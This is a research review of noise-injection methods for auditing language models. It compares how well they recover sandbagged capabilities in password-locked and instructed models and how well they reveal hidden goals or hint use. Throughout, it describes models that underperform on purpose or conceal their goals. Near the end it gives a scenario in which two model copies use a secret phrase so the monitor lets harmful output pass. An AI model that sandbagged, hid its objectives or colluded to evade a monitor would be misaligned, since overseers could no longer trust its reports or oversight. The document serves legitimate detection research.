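They tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions. They measured the share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores that each method recovered.

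| Method | Share of the gap recovered, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90% to 103% |
| Weight noise | 0% to 3% |
| Same change along a random direction | 0% to 1% |

The noise result probably understates what the method can do. In the 32-billion-weight model, the gap was 98 points, so the locked model must have scored 2% or less. The questions have four options, and the scoring always takes the model's preferred letter as its answer. Noise strong enough to wreck the model should therefore have raised the score to about 25% by guessing, which would count as recovering nearly a quarter of the gap. Noise recovered 0%, which suggests that it was too weak to disturb the model much or that, unlike Tice and colleagues, Le and colleagues did not use the best score from a wide search. Le and colleagues don't report the noise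 strengths or the number of draws.

Their analysis of the lock suggests why even well-tuned noise might not work well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component along v was -28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers gradually moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Noise would have to push the activations far in one particular direction before accuracy visibly improved, which a moderate random change is unlikely to do.

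Grafting also needs information that noise injection doesn't. The researchers took the honest activations from the model with its password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, and pairs from school science also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. But the pairs had to come from the same kind of sandbagging. A direction taken from a model instructed to fail recovered about 0% when applied to a password-locked one. Estimating the direction without the password recovered only about 28%.

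A stronger kind of lock, circuit-breaking, also defeated grafting. It trains a model to scramble its internal activations when the password is missing. Against the researchers' own circuit-broken model, grafting recovered -11% of the gap and fine-tuning at most 19%. On another team's model, grafting recovered 89% when the researchers scored only the chosen letter, but the model's text was often incoherent. Recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Scoring only the chosen letter could exaggerate the success of noise injection in the same way.

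### Noise compared with a helpful opening phrase

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of noise injection in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They chose the settings for every method on 400 separate questions, then reported the average of five trials on new ones. This meant that a lucky result on the test questions could not inflate the score, as it can with the improvement ratio.

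The researchers also tried prefill, a short opening phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on MMLU for four models that they had instructed to sandbag. The noise column includes the standard deviation across trials.

| Model | No intervention | Weight noise | Opening phrase | Fine-tuning (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% ± 2.8 | 30.8% | 64.9% |
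| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% ± 7.8 | 67.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% ± 8.2 | 42.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% ± 19.3 | 27.8% | 74.5% |

Noise raised the score in three of the four models, which supports the original finding that it can work on instructed sandbagging. The gain in Llama varied greatly between trials, similar to the earlier replication with a small Qwen model, where the gain depended on the random seed. Noise made no clear difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

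The opening phrase worked better than noise in Qwen, which fits the idea that noise sometimes helps only by changing how a reply begins. Noise worked better than the phrase in Llama, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The password-locked models gave different results. On two locked versions of Mistral, noise gave scores of 15.6% and 15.5%, while the opening phrase gave 57.0% and 50.3%. On two circuit-broken versions, noise gave 0.0% and 0.1%. If the questions had four options, as they probably did, guessing would have scored about 25%, so the noisy models must have still been avoiding the right answers or no longer giving answers that the scoring program could read.

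Niyigaba and colleagues were promoting their own method, which examines attention heads. An attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel and each pick out information from earlier tokens. The researchers measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across questions, grouped heads that tended to vary together, and compared honest with sandbagging prompts. Under sandbagging, heads had fewer strong connections within their groups.

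Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised instructed Mistral's MMLU score from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22.4%. In Qwen the score rose from 27.3% to 64.8%, compared with 27.1% for random heads. Across all four models, the same treatment lowered an honest model's score by at most 1.25 points. Switching off a few chosen heads removed much of the underperformance, but switching off as many random heads had almost no effect, which casts doubt on the idea that sandbagging is fragile in general.

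### Admitting to a hint

Besides an ability, a model might hide its reasons for an answer or its goals. In 2025 Fabien Roger, who had also worked on the original noise-injection study, tested whether noise makes models reveal such secrets.

He used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a random vector to its activations a quarter of the way through its layers. In one experiment, the prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions in which a small square marked the correct answer. In the question the model had to answer, the square marked a wrong option. The model usually chose that option, but when asked why, it usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often.

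As a control, Roger also ran the experiment with examples that contained no squares, and the noisy model never mentioned squares. The admissions were therefore not just a random product of noise, although the model may have been describing what was in the prompt rather than reporting that it had followed the hint.

Roger found similar effects in two other cases. When the prompt said the user was four years old and asked how Santa makes presents, noise made the model more likely to describe Santa as fiction. When the prompt told the model to answer sums like a toddler who can't count, noise clearly helped it answer correctly when it didn't write out its reasoning. The effect was smaller when it could reason first, partly because the model tended to ignore the instruction and solve the problem properly.

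He also tried MELBO, a method that searches for activation changes with a large effect on the rest of the model. It produced truthful explanations of the hint more often than random noise did.

These results did not carry over well to a password-locked mathematics model, which Roger tested on 32 difficult problems that require written reasoning. When the model always picked the most likely token (a temperature of 0), noise did not improve its performance. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only slightly.

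With the password, the model kept most of its accuracy in mathematics until the noise became quite strong. Weaker noise therefore left the skill largely intact, but the lock still worked at those levels too. The lock also has many chances to take effect again during a long solution, whereas noise has to change only one letter of a multiple-choice answer.

### Telling two similar models apart

Noise has done better at the narrower task of identifying which of two similar models is misaligned. In *Poser* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Caden Juang and Severin Field trained 648 language models to be either benign or malicious. The detection methods had to pick out the malicious model in a pair using only prompts to which both gave the same replies, so the replies could not reveal which was malicious. Of the methods they tested, adding noise to the activations worked best.

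This might work because two models can give the same reply for different reasons, one because it always behaves well and the other because it has judged that misbehaving would be noticed. A disturbance that upsets that judgment may change only the second model's reply.

But having the pair makes the task much easier than most audits. Noise changes many things about a model's replies, and a benign twin shows which changes to expect when nothing is hidden. The blue team in the auditing game had no such twin, and noise raised the scores of unlocked models as well. A developer might have a near twin, such as an earlier version of the same model, but only if it had good reason to trust that version.

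### A hidden goal in a model trained to conceal it

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried noise in a harder setting in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which describes another contest between teams. One team trained a hidden goal into a model, and other teams had to find out what it was. The model was also trained not to reveal anything related to the goal.

The researchers asked the model questions such as what might explain its odd behaviour, and added the same random vector to its middle-layer activations at every token. At the most effective noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of replies revealed the goal, compared with between 0.1% and 0.2% without noise.

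Marks considers this roughly fivefold increase "not very large", but it would save an auditor some work. The auditor would need about 430 replies with noise, or between 1,500 and 3,000 without it, to have a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once. Either number is easy to generate, but it is hard to recognise the true reply among hundreds of others.

Marks also cautions against reading too much into the result. The training against disclosure may have given the model something like a reflex to avoid certain subjects. He compares the effect of noise to drunkenness, which impairs people's ability to plan but leaves their reflexes mostly intact. If noise affects models similarly, it would do little against a trained reflex but more against a model that reasons about what to conceal each time it replies. His team also tried only one way of adding noise, and adding it at other layers or using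 a separate vector for each token might have worked better.

The distinction could explain why noise works less well on locked models than on instructed ones. Cedar was trained directly to imitate a weaker model, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that such training may produce behavioural reflexes without the model understanding that it is underperforming. Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading about an incentive and reached a perfect score under noise, also fits this explanation. But that is a single case, and an instruction in a prompt may simply be easier to disrupt than anything stored in the weights. Nobody has compared the two kinds of concealment in the same model with restraints of equal strength.

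### When a rare revelation is useful

A secret revealed in one reply out of 100 or 1,000 is useful only if the auditor can check it. Suppose that out of 1,000 noisy replies, seven name the model's true goal and 50 name false goals that the noise produced. An auditor who picked one of these claims at random would be right about one time in eight.

False claims do little harm if they can be tested. An auditor could treat each claimed goal as a prediction of how the model will behave in a new situation, then check it. This takes effort for every claim, and a vague goal might fit almost any behaviour. Admissions about a hint are easier to check when the auditor wrote the prompt, but in that case the auditor already knew the secret.

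Roger's best example is a secret phrase that two copies of a model could use to collude. Developers may use one copy to monitor another for harmful output, and the phrase would signal the monitor to let something pass. An auditor has almost no hope of guessing the phrase, but anyone who has a candidate can easily test it by adding it to an obviously harmful output and checking whether the monitor still flags it.

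Here a success rate of one in 10,000 would be valuable. About 30,000 replies from the noised model would give a 95% chance of producing the phrase at least once, and an automatic test could discard the rest. Ordinary training by reward might never find the phrase if the model always avoided writing it. Once noise had produced a few successes, the developer could train the model on them to make the hidden behaviour more frequent.

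Roger tried this last step on the password-locked mathematics model. In each round, he generated 640 answers, with noise in some runs, kept 64 for training and then tested the model without noise. Noise never really helped, because it produced too few good answers to train on. This counts seriously against the proposal, since correct mathematical answers are easy to check and the model was known to have the ability.

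He calls the results so far "lukewarm" and thinks the outlook is especially poor for complex behaviour that takes many tokens, which is also where auditors most need help. He argues for continuing because researchers have tried only a small part of what is possible. Some support comes from the same family of mathematics models, where MELBO's developer later reported finding an activation change that raised a password-locked model's score from 3% to 23%. Searching for influential directions may therefore succeed where random draws fail, although most of that model's hidden ability probably remained hidden.

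Roger also proposes a use of noise that does not require the auditor to know which revelations are true. If a noisy model's output looks seriously misaligned, the developer could train the model, with the same noise still present, to make that output less likely. The hope is that this training would weaken any real hidden tendency behind the output, and do little harm if the output was only a product of the noise. He suggests trying this on models with a planted backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, because the researchers would know the trigger and could check whether the training had removed the behaviour.
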